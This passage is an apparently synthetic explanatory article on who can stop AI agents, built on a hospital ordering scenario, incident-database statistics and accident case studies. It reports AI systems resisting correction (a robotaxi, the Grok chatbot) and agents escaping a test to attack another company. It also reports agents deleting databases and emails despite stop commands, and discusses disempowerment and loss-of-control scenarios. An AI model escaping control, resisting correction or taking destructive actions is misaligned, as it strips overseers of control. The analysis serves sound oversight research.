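# Who may stop an AI-driven process: authority to intervene, escalation and time-limited delegation

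## What does it take to stop an AI-driven process?

An AI-driven process is a chain of events that AI systems carry forward. It may be a task done by one program, such as buying supplies for a hospital, or a change across a whole economy over years. People and monitoring software often detect that such a process is going wrong while there is still time to prevent harm. To stop it, someone needs the technical means, the right to use them, evidence that justifies the step, and people in charge who will listen. Law, computer security and safety engineering each deal with parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

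Many of these processes run through AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface to pursue goals, often set by users in ordinary language, with much less human oversight or help. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) writes that agents have direct access to tools, so they take actions that a chatbot would only describe. Perez also distinguishes the AI model from the program around it. The model produces a request to send an email, for example, but nothing happens until the program that holds the email account carries out the request. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as closing the account will stop it, whatever the model produces.

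Suppose a hospital uses an agent to keep its stores full. The agent reads the stock records and orders from a supplier. One morning the supplier's confirmations stop arriving, so the agent treats its order as unsent and sends it again several times. The order is for a refrigerated medicine with a short shelf life, and the supplier takes nothing back once its lorry leaves at four o'clock. A clerk notices the duplicates at ten past one. An engineer can cut the agent's access to the ordering system, and a manager has the authority to order the engineer to do so. That would prevent further orders but would not cancel the duplicates, which are already in the supplier's system.

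An *intervention* is any act that slows, limits, suspends, reverses or stops a process. The hospital's *intervention window*, the time in which an intervention would be useful, runs from ten past one until four.

The agent's right to buy things comes from *delegation*, giving another person or system the right to decide within stated limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sorts the possible limits into types that access-control software can check. A hospital could let the agent buy only from approved suppliers, only until the end of the month, or, for large sums, only with the approval of two out of three managers. It could also limit how many times agents may pass the right to other agents. People can delegate the right to stop in the same way. For example, the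 manager could tell the clerk in advance that the stores may freeze orders for an afternoon.

*Escalation* means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge, as when the clerk phones the manager. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents while they run, in which escalation suspends the agent until the higher authority answers. If the manager is in a meeting until five, the outcome depends on the *default*, meaning what happens if nobody decides before the deadline. The agent sends no more orders under the suspending design, but keeps sending them if the clerk only phones. In both cases, the lorry still leaves with the orders the supplier has already received.

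### Detect, understand, decide, act

An intervention usually takes four steps. The clerk detects that the same order has gone out three times. Someone works out whether that is a fault or a deliberate stock-up before a holiday. Someone decides what to do, and someone acts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives a related list for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control: detection, verification, response and recovery. Response consists of containment, which arrests the incident, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the containment. The sequence matters in the hospital too, because the duplicate orders will start again if the engineer restores the agent's access before anyone has repaired the confirmations. Gruetzemacher's list has no separate step for the decision, the only step that neither the clerk nor the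 engineer can take.

People sometimes skip steps or take them out of order. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) compares two accounts of how experts make decisions. Jens Rasmussen developed the decision ladder from the spoken commentary of experienced workers in thermal power stations. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed model from more than 150 interviews with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and other experienced people. Both found that experts with a familiar problem rarely compare options. They recognise the situation, and a typical response comes to mind. On Rasmussen's ladder, experienced workers skip large parts of the sequence, enter it midway, or move through it backwards.

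An engineer who has seen this fault before might cut the agent's access as soon as they see the log. One who has not might pause the agent for ten minutes to see whether the duplicates stop, acting before they understand the fault. But these shortcuts depend on experience, and Naikar notes that experts mostly fall back on the full sequence when a task is unfamiliar. A hospital in its first year with a purchasing agent has nobody with the relevant experience, so it should plan for the full sequence, which is slower.

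Machines can take over some of the steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent, and stresses that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A clerk who used to read every order may now read only the ones a monitor flags. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a prototype with a watcher program that tracks signals such as the number of retries and escalates when there are too many. A check of that kind could have caught the hospital's agent before the clerk did. A hard spending cap goes further because it takes effect as soon as the limit is reached, without anyone having to understand the problem first.

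### Four requirements for a stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides most of the problem, because stopping is an institutional practice and the switch is only its technical part. Perez breaks the practice into four components:

- **Technical affordances**: which interruptions are possible, at what point, how quickly, and with what collateral harm. A plainer name is the *capacity to stop*.
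- **Interruption authority**: who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. This is the *authority to stop*.
- **Epistemic triggers**: what evidence or signals suffice to justify the intervention, or the *trigger* for short.
- **Epistemic standing**: whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop, or simply *standing*.

Each can be missing while the other three are present. Suppose everyone accepts the clerk's evidence, the manager gives the order at once, and the engineer revokes the agent's password. The lorry still leaves with the duplicates, because nobody at the hospital has the capacity to halt what is already in the supplier's system. Zhu and Wang (2026) analyse the general problem in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An agent's task can leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs, further credentials and reservations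 at other companies. In their counterexample, a controller gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the credential and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker can still turn an earlier reservation into a real effect.

Zhu and Wang also tested this problem. A late effect of this kind still got through when they cancelled the task, and when they retired the authority at its source. It no longer got through once the receiving system also blocked work under the old authority. The tests involved no real outside providers, so they show that the gap exists but not how often it matters. Zhu and Wang also guard against stopping too much. If the hospital's agent also buys for the pharmacy under a separate approval, revoking everything stops good orders along with bad ones, so their protocol preserves work that has its own valid authorisation. Where evidence is missing,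 the protocol returns "indeterminate" and never counts a timeout as success. A hospital that has asked the supplier to cancel and heard nothing back should likewise treat the outcome as unknown.

A process that could be halted in seconds may keep running because nobody available has the authority to stop it. The supplier has agreed to drop any order the hospital disowns, the rules name duplicate orders as grounds for a halt, and nobody doubts the clerk. But the engineer may change the agent's access only on the manager's instruction, and the manager is on a plane. Perez thinks the central difficulty with agents is that the means to stop them are scattered among different parties. The party with legal authority may lack the technical capacity, the party best placed to recognise the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt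 it. In the hospital, the manager has the legal authority, the clerk is best placed to recognise the danger, and the supplier would profit from the duplicate orders.

Suppose now that the manager is at the next desk, the engineer is ready and everyone trusts the clerk's word, but the hospital has no rule about what counts as a fault. Three identical orders look odd but don't prove anything, so the manager asks for more evidence, which arrives at half past four. The hospital lacks a trigger, a rule written in advance for when to stop the process. Such a rule is fairly easy to write for duplicate orders and much harder to write for drift. Perez gives the example of an assistant that leaves its assigned task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step warrants a halt.

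Standing, the right to have a report or objection considered, is easy to confuse with the authority to stop a process. Suppose the hospital does have a rule that two identical orders in a day justify a halt, and the manager and the engineer are both ready to apply it. However, the hospital accepts fault reports only from the purchasing department or the agent's own dashboard. The clerk works in the stores and so cannot file a report, and the dashboard shows a single order because the agent has recorded only one. The clerk wants the hospital to consider the observation and is not asking for authority to halt the agent. A ward nurse who knows that the extra stock was deliberate also needs standing, to contest the halt.

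Perez's list is a good check on whether a stop is possible at all, but it is less helpful on timing. Perez counts speed among the technical affordances, but time also passes while the clerk looks for the manager and the manager weighs the evidence. People also sometimes fail to act even when all four requirements are met.

### Grades of intervention

Perez has a further complaint about the kill switch, which is that it makes stopping look like a choice between on and off. Designers of agent controls have come to a similar view. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, replaces the choice between allowing and killing with a ladder of containment steps, and it has operators specify a maximum time to halt and a probability that the intervention succeeds. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) laid out grades for companies that release AI models, from restricting certain features or uses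 up to pulling the model from the market and keeping it off until an independent review approves its return. In the hospital the grades might look like this:

| Grade | What the hospital does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Allows the agent one order an hour | Duplicates, at a lower rate |
| Limit | Lets the agent draft orders but not send them | Stock checks and drafting |
| Suspend | Pauses the agent for two hours | Orders the supplier already holds |
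| Reverse | Cancels the duplicates with the supplier | The agent, unless someone also pauses it |
| Stop | Revokes the agent's access for good | Orders the supplier already holds, and any other agents |
| Full shutdown | Switches off every purchasing agent and orders by phone | Orders the supplier already holds |

Reversal acts on the effects and leaves the agent alone, so the hospital needs it alongside one of the other grades.

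Heavier grades do more harm when the alarm turns out to be wrong. A *false stop* is a halt ordered when no serious harm was coming, and a *missed stop* is a failure to halt when it was. A full shutdown on a false alarm could leave a ward without dressings, whereas a one-hour pause on the same alarm does almost no harm. Light grades therefore allow people to act before they fully understand the problem, which is valuable when they must decide before the lorry leaves at four.

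The best place for a light intervention is just before a step that nobody can undo. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates internal, reversible steps from external, binding ones. Drafting an order is internal, but sending it binds the hospital to an outsider. In the paper's proposed design, the agent cannot take a consequential step directly. A connector holds the credentials and must obtain fresh permission for each step, which may be allowed, held, escalated or denied. Retries go through the same check and carry an idempotency key, a label that lets software recognise a repeated request. This check would probably have stopped the hospital's second order.

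### Permission to run and power to stop

*Time-limited authority* ends at a set time unless someone renews it. The limit can apply to the agent's permission to run, so that the agent must stop when the time is up, or to someone's power to stop the agent, so that the person can no longer stop it after that time.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that gives an agent the right to act between two set times. After the second time, the right expires without anyone having to act. Revoking it early, if the agent misbehaves, is a separate power. If the hospital's agent had needed a new permission every noon, it would have lost the right to order an hour before the clerk saw anything, provided nobody had renewed the permission out of habit.

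The manager's power to stop could also have a time limit. For example, a freeze on purchasing might lapse after 48 hours, and purchasing would restart unless the manager renewed the freeze with reasons. A rule worded only as "this expires on Friday" is dangerous if staff disagree about whether it covers the permission to order or the freeze. A lapsed permission can leave the hospital unable to order over a holiday weekend, and a lapsed freeze can put an unrepaired agent back to work. An expiry date also doesn't stop orders that have already reached the supplier. Zhu and Wang point out that short-lived credentials work only when every use goes through the issuer, and when the limit also covers credentials derived from the first one and operations that other systems have already accepted.

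### Sudden failures and slow transitions

The duplicate orders have a clear beginning, one agent behind them and a deadline. The same hospital might instead use an agent that works well for ten years, without any malfunction. During that time, neither this hospital nor others replace the buyers who retire, and the supplier closes its telephone line. After ten years, the manager still has the authority to switch the agent off and the engineer still knows how, but the wards would run out of supplies within days if they did.

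*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar contrast at the scale of civilisation. In its sequence for a sudden catastrophe, a hazardous process has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, and then recovery fails. In its sequence for permanent human disempowerment, authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, and people eventually lose every realistic means of restoring it. This second sequence does not include a failed attempt to intervene. The paper adds that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights and the option of replacing the system.

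Stopping a sudden failure takes either an automatic device or someone on duty who already has permission to halt the process. Stopping a slow transition takes people who review years of small changes together, have the standing to judge their total effect harmful, and can keep an alternative working in the meantime. Gruetzemacher instead distinguishes deliberate from accidental losses of control. Where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures that people authorise step by step. For accidental losses, among which Gruetzemacher includes gradual disempowerment, the recommendation is circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions prepared in advance and quick to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Circuit breakers suit runaway interactions between agents better than they suit the ten-year hospital case, because they need a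 measured threshold and a buyer's retirement doesn't cross one.

Controls on individual agents do not fill the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, but notes that meeting all ten would not exclude risks that spread through society to people with no part in an agent's operation. The hospital could still set its own threshold, such as a minimum number of staff who can place an order by phone. Someone would have to choose the number, check it every year, and have the authority to halt further automation when the count falls below it.

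## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and what is missing when they are not?

Perez gives the most detailed answer, based on a search for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI systems. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents analysed (80%). In about a third of those 972, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the rest, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority or the technology for it was missing. Overall, legal authority was usually what was missing, but for AI agents it was usually the technology.

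### How Perez coded the incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, maintains the database, mostly from news reports. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version to develop the coding rules and coded the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. For each incident, each model read the database's summary and up to eight of the linked reports, without seeing the other's answers.

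The models classified each incident by whether the AI system was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213. The coding rules were final before either model saw any of the 1,400 incidents. The rules for settling disagreements were set after both models had finished and Perez had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents, so they are a weaker safeguard against bias. Under these rules, Perez assumed in most doubtful cases that a stop had occurred, which works against the paper's thesis. The opposite assumption would raise the no-stop rate to about 86%.

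Perez did not count an apology, a later patch, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop. Perez did record a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The two cases look similar, so the 80% depends partly on how a coder treats withdrawals that come after the first injury.

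### Who made the 241 stops

In the other 241 incidents, the system was stopped. Developers and operators stopped it in 76 cases. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Regulators and other executive bodies stopped it in 58 cases, the best known being the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Courts stopped it in 41 cases, and platforms or infrastructure companies, such as cloud providers, in 34. A technical cut-off built into the system, which most people would call a kill switch, accounted for only 32 stops, about 13% of the total.

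Built-in cut-offs may work more often than the database suggests. When one works early enough, there is no harm and usually no news report, so the incident is not recorded. Court orders and fleet groundings are public, so they are more likely to be recorded.

Another catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, gives a rough cross-check. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched its 2,109 entries for AI systems that organisations had abandoned and found 91, about 4%. That is well below the 20% of incidents in which Perez found a stop, but the count omits most temporary halts because Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that later went back into service. Pressure from users, experts, campaigners or the press contributed to the decision to abandon the system in about half of the cases.

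### What was missing in the other 972

Incidents without a stop were coded by what could have stopped the system. A stop counted as *available* if someone could have activated it, either by pressing a switch or by using a legal power. It counted as *possible but absent* if someone would first have had to create the means or the power. No incidents fell into the last category, for those that nobody could have stopped even in principle.

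In 340 of the 972 incidents, a way to stop the system existed but was not used. In the other 632, one could have existed but did not, because nobody had the authority to intervene (506 incidents) or the technology was missing (126). Authority was missing in the case of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions, although researchers had documented that it was inaccurate and racially skewed. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. Technology was missing in 2016, when a Tesla driver was killed after the car, on Autopilot, drove under a white lorry. Its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky, and no device then existed that would have recognised the danger in time.

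"Authority" here has a wider meaning than the authority to stop, and can include cases where a company was free to switch off its own system but nobody could compel it to. Coders may disagree about whether a stop was available in such cases, because the company could have made it but nobody could require it. Of the two models, one coded the stop as available and the other as absent in 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez counted the stop as available but unused where no other rule applied, so the figure of 340 partly reflects that convention.

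The table splits the results by type of system, which also reveals a reversal that the overall ratio of 506 to 126 does not show. Perez classes AI agents, including self-driving cars and patrol robots, as agentic, and systems that support a human decision as assistive. The columns for stops made and stops left unused were calculated by subtraction from the published totals and percentages.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
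|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

For agentic systems, technology was missing six times as often as authority. Physical harm shows the same reversal, with 13 gaps in authority and 51 in technology, whereas economic harm had 128 and 11. The headline figure therefore mostly describes deepfakes, misinformation and biased scoring, which make up most of the database. A lawmaker who relied on it might give a regulator the power to halt AI systems and expect that to deal with most of the problem. That power would have helped with COMPAS, but not with the Tesla, because its cameras did not detect the lorry.

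The reversal rests on few cases. Of the 30 agentic incidents that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and 6 software agents. Of the 51 physical harms, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez had not planned this breakdown and calls it exploratory.

Of the 82 agentic incidents in the table that nobody stopped, 47 (57%) had a stop available, compared with 26% for non-agentic systems. So the most common failure with agentic systems was that somebody could have stopped them and didn't. A new legal power or a better switch would not necessarily have changed that.

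Systems very rarely resisted being stopped or corrected. Perez found two that did: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept inserting the same political claims into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. But the database is weak evidence of how rarely current agents resist, because half of its incidents date from 2024 or earlier and it ends before July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

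### How reliable the counts are

Before anyone resolved their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the coders would agree if each kept its own mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For feasibility, kappa was 0.32, which implies a chance agreement of about 41%. The models' agreement was 19 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 59.

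The models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but kappa was only 0.46. "No stop" was such a common answer that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents, which leaves little room to improve on chance. Kappa is therefore a harsh measure of how reliable the figure of 972 is. It does give good reason for caution about the division into 340 and 632, where raw agreement was also low. There is no agreement figure for the division into missing authority and missing technology, because Perez recorded that division only in the final coding.

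As a check, Perez looked only at the 677 incidents that both models had coded identically, and found no stop in 83% of them. This agreement is limited evidence, because two models can make the same mistake. When Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen from the harder cases, 5 needed correction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models coded the incidents, and reports a correlation of 0.82 between their errors. Neither study tested the coding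 of incidents, but both suggest that having people code a random sample would be a better check than using a second model.

The treatment of deepfakes matters even more for the 506. The coding rules counted any harm from AI-generated content that spread through platforms as a gap in authority, on the grounds that the main things missing were a legal duty to take the content down and a remedy that works across borders. But the same rules also state that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, which is a technical limit. When Perez recoded as technical the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement, the share attributed to missing authority fell from 80% to 68%.

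That test is too mild, because the models had also applied the rule while coding. The rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, authority would be missing in 257 of 632 cases (41%), no longer a majority. Counting them all as technical would go too far, since a platform can delete a deepfake once someone reports it, and a law can set a deadline for doing so. But the claim that authority is usually missing depends heavily on one debatable decision about deepfakes.

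The database also has gaps. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that it relies on media reports, and that only 5.8% of incidents added since the editors began collecting official responses have one from the developer or operator. If a company switched a system off and no journalist reported it, the models would have found no stop. Harms that someone averted in time are even less likely to appear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Both gaps make stops look rarer than they are. The 80% is best read as the share of publicised AI harms with no reported stop, not as the probability that a dangerous system will keep running.

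### When people try to stop an agent

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied failures between agents and the people who use or encounter them. They started from 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, searched for agent products and related words, and kept 695 incidents after checking the sources. Their definition of an agent is broad and takes in chatbots and voice assistants. They rated 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy. They then sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and one incident could belong to several. Four kinds concern control over the agent:

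| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a human, and the attempt fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or put right the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Comparing the 60 out of 695 with the 972 out of 1,213 does not show that most agents can be stopped in time, because the two studies counted different things. Perez checked every incident for whether anything stopped the system. Wang and colleagues applied a label only where the sources described that particular breakdown, so the other 635 incidents include many in which stopping never came up, such as a chatbot that invented newspaper articles. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public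 record and do not measure how often each failure happens. Their search also missed cases, since 23 of a sample of 280 records it had passed over belonged in the study. The two studies are also not independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database.

The coding is more consistent, though. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 both for failures that left no time to intervene and for failed attempts to stop. That is much higher than 0.32, probably because telling whether a report describes a failed stop is easier than judging what might have stopped a system.

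The taxonomy also covers stops that came too late and stops that failed, neither of which has its own category in Perez's scale. In 2026 a coding agent working on a routine task for PocketOS deleted the company's main database and all the backups in about nine seconds. The company had the authority to stop the agent but no time to do so. In another case, a director at Meta watched an agent built with the OpenClaw software start deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox. The director sent stop commands from a phone, but they had no effect. By the time the director reached a computer and ended the process, more than 200 emails were permanently lost.

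These cases fit the finding that when no stop is available for an agent, the gap is usually technical. They add examples of software agents, which were involved in only six of Perez's technical gaps. They also show that a technical gap can exist even when there is an off switch. The OpenClaw agent had one, but it was on a computer in another place. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control usually did so from outside the interface they used to instruct the agent. In one case in Germany, a voice assistant was playing music in a flat at two in the morning and its owner could not turn it off by phone, so the police entered the flat to unplug it.

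## Why do people who see a danger fail to stop it?

Perez's incident counts show that people often do not stop a process when they could, but they do not show why. Investigators of accidents in chemical plants, share trading and aviation have examined the reasons more closely. In some cases, people noticed an alarm but explained it away. In others, warnings went to staff who had no duty to read them. The hardest cases to explain are those in which people had the means and the authority to stop, and sometimes orders to, but carried on.

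### Alarms that staff explained away

On 15 November 2014, about 11 tonnes of methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, escaped at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, and killed four workers. The control panel had shown 32 gas alarms in the 17 hours before the accident. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the events in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019).

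The unit had shut down five days earlier. Water had entered a feed pipe and, in the cold, formed an ice-like plug with the chemical. Workers ran hot water over the pipe to melt the plug and opened valves into a waste-gas line to give the expanding liquid somewhere to go. Some of the valves they opened let gas into the air, which set off the alarms and left a strong smell. Some staff attributed the alarms to this work and did not treat them as an emergency. Early on the Saturday, the plug melted and the liquid ran into the waste-gas line. Workers who did not know this went to drain the line, a routine job, and the chemical poured out onto the floor.

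Staff treated the alarms as harmless, although they had correctly identified what set them off. The alarms went off at 25 parts per million, two and a half times the legal ceiling for workplace exposure, so even a "routine" alarm indicated a serious release. The CSB describes their response as normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept a lower standard as normal. Staff had also come to rely on smell to find leaks. But people can smell methyl mercaptan at two parts per billion, far below the legal limit, so a smell they noticed every week was a poor guide to danger.

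*Alarm fatigue* is the usual name for what happens when people get so many alarms that they stop responding properly. It tends to suggest false alarms, but accurate ones can have the same effect. A standard rule of probability explains why:

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is danger ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

An alarm is weaker evidence of danger when routine work often sets it off. Suppose the odds of a dangerous leak are 1 to 100, and such a leak would certainly set off an alarm within the hour. If repair work alone sets off an alarm in half of all hours, an alarm only doubles the odds, to 2 to 100. If repair work does so in one hour out of 100, an alarm makes a dangerous leak as likely as not. La Porte had almost two alarms an hour, so one more would hardly have stood out. Fewer routine releases, or a rule to leave the building at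 every alarm, would have made each alarm more useful. A monitor that flags an AI agent's harmless retries all day has the same weakness.

Judgement was only part of the problem at La Porte. The building had no warning lights or sirens for toxic gas, and the plant relied on control-room staff to pass on alarms by word of mouth. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that investigators also found no methyl mercaptan detectors on the third floor, where the leak began. Although the 32 alarms were a missed chance to avoid the deaths, the CSB attributed the release itself to flawed engineering design and a lack of safeguards.

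### Warnings that nobody had to read

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of an error in its automated trading. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that used to switch it on. The function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling.

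The first warning came at 8:01, when an internal system began automatically emailing staff an error message that named the old function. It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million for each of those minutes.

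The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if its monitoring procedures had covered the emails. That is easier to see afterwards, since the 97 emails may not have stood out at the time if many similar messages arrived on an ordinary day. But no one at Knight had the job of reading them, so even a very unusual message could have gone unread.

Senior staff did notice the second warning, which was large positions building up in one account at the opening. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also pooled positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the large ones came from. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed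 the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight could have stopped the system, but it had no trigger for staff to disconnect it first and diagnose the problem later. Disconnecting would have interrupted a system that normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but the cost would have been small compared with losses of $10 million a minute. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, which took effect when profits or losses passed a limit, but Knight had not linked anything similar to the firm's total exposure.

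### A required stop that pilots rarely make

Airlines do have a written trigger for abandoning a landing. If an aircraft's speed, height or alignment is outside set limits late in the approach, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. About 4% of all approaches are unstable, according to the Foundation's announcement of the results, *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). So out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and crews continue about 388 of them.

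The pilots have the controls, the authority and a clear rule. To find out why they still continue unstable approaches, the project surveyed pilots and airline managers around the world. Pilots had little awareness of the risk and thought the criteria were unrealistic for everyday flying. Managers were mostly disengaged from the problem, and the industry had come to accept that crews ignore the rule. A pilot who continues an unstable approach usually lands safely and faces no questions, which makes it easier to continue the next one.

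Some of the 388 crews may have been right to land, because a go-around has its own dangers. Crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing is the greater risk, and they suspect that the foundation's existing guidance encourages go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. The 3% is a good measure of how often pilots follow the rule, but counting every other landing as a dangerous mistake would overstate how often pilots make one.

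The possible benefit is also less certain than the report suggests. An earlier study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway, found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis say going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. That figure appears to be 83% of the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing. If so, it assumes that all of those accidents are as preventable as runway excursions. Also, just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach, so always obeying the rule on unstable approaches would not have prevented them.

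### Two accidents on one escalator

People need no training or permission to press an escalator's stop button. In 2026 the same escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped two people, and bystanders pressed the button for only one of them.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February, a man fell at the bottom of the escalator, and the steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on surveillance video and Boston press reports, reports that more than a dozen people passed him and two briefly tried to help, but none pressed the button. The inspector on duty was working through the station's opening checklist. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal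 MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by phoned the emergency services after about 18 minutes, while Infobae reports that nobody had contacted them when the employee arrived.

The transit authority responded with a campaign reminding riders that they could press the button. In July the escalator caught a woman's clothing and she fell. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the rider just ahead of her pressed the button. The woman escaped with a hand injury. According to Perez, about two minutes passed before the escalator stopped.

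The two accidents show that people can leave a marked button unused for 20 minutes even though they need no permission to press it, and that members of the public can also press it quickly. They do not show that the campaign made the difference. The second rider may have learned about the button from video of the first accident, which had been in the news since May. That rider was also right in front of the woman who fell, whereas many of those who passed the man were on a staircase alongside. The difference could also be due to chance. If bystanders press the button in half of such accidents whatever the authority does, one failure followed by one success will happen a quarter of the time.

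*Escalator Safety* (City of Cambridge, 2026) reports that in June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had trapped someone, and rescuers freed the person unhurt. This is consistent with a successful campaign, but also with the view that people usually help. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Having someone on watch may matter more than publicity. *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (WMSC, 2026) records that a station manager in Washington shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a passenger fell.

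Publicizing an escalator's stop button is risky, because an emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. Perez recounts that the authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

### When is a stop worth it?

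The pilots and the Washington authority faced the same trade-off, between false stops and missed stops. A simple model makes it exact. Let *p* be the probability that serious harm is coming, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of a false stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pH*. If a stop always works and costs nothing when the danger is real, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is better when

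*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

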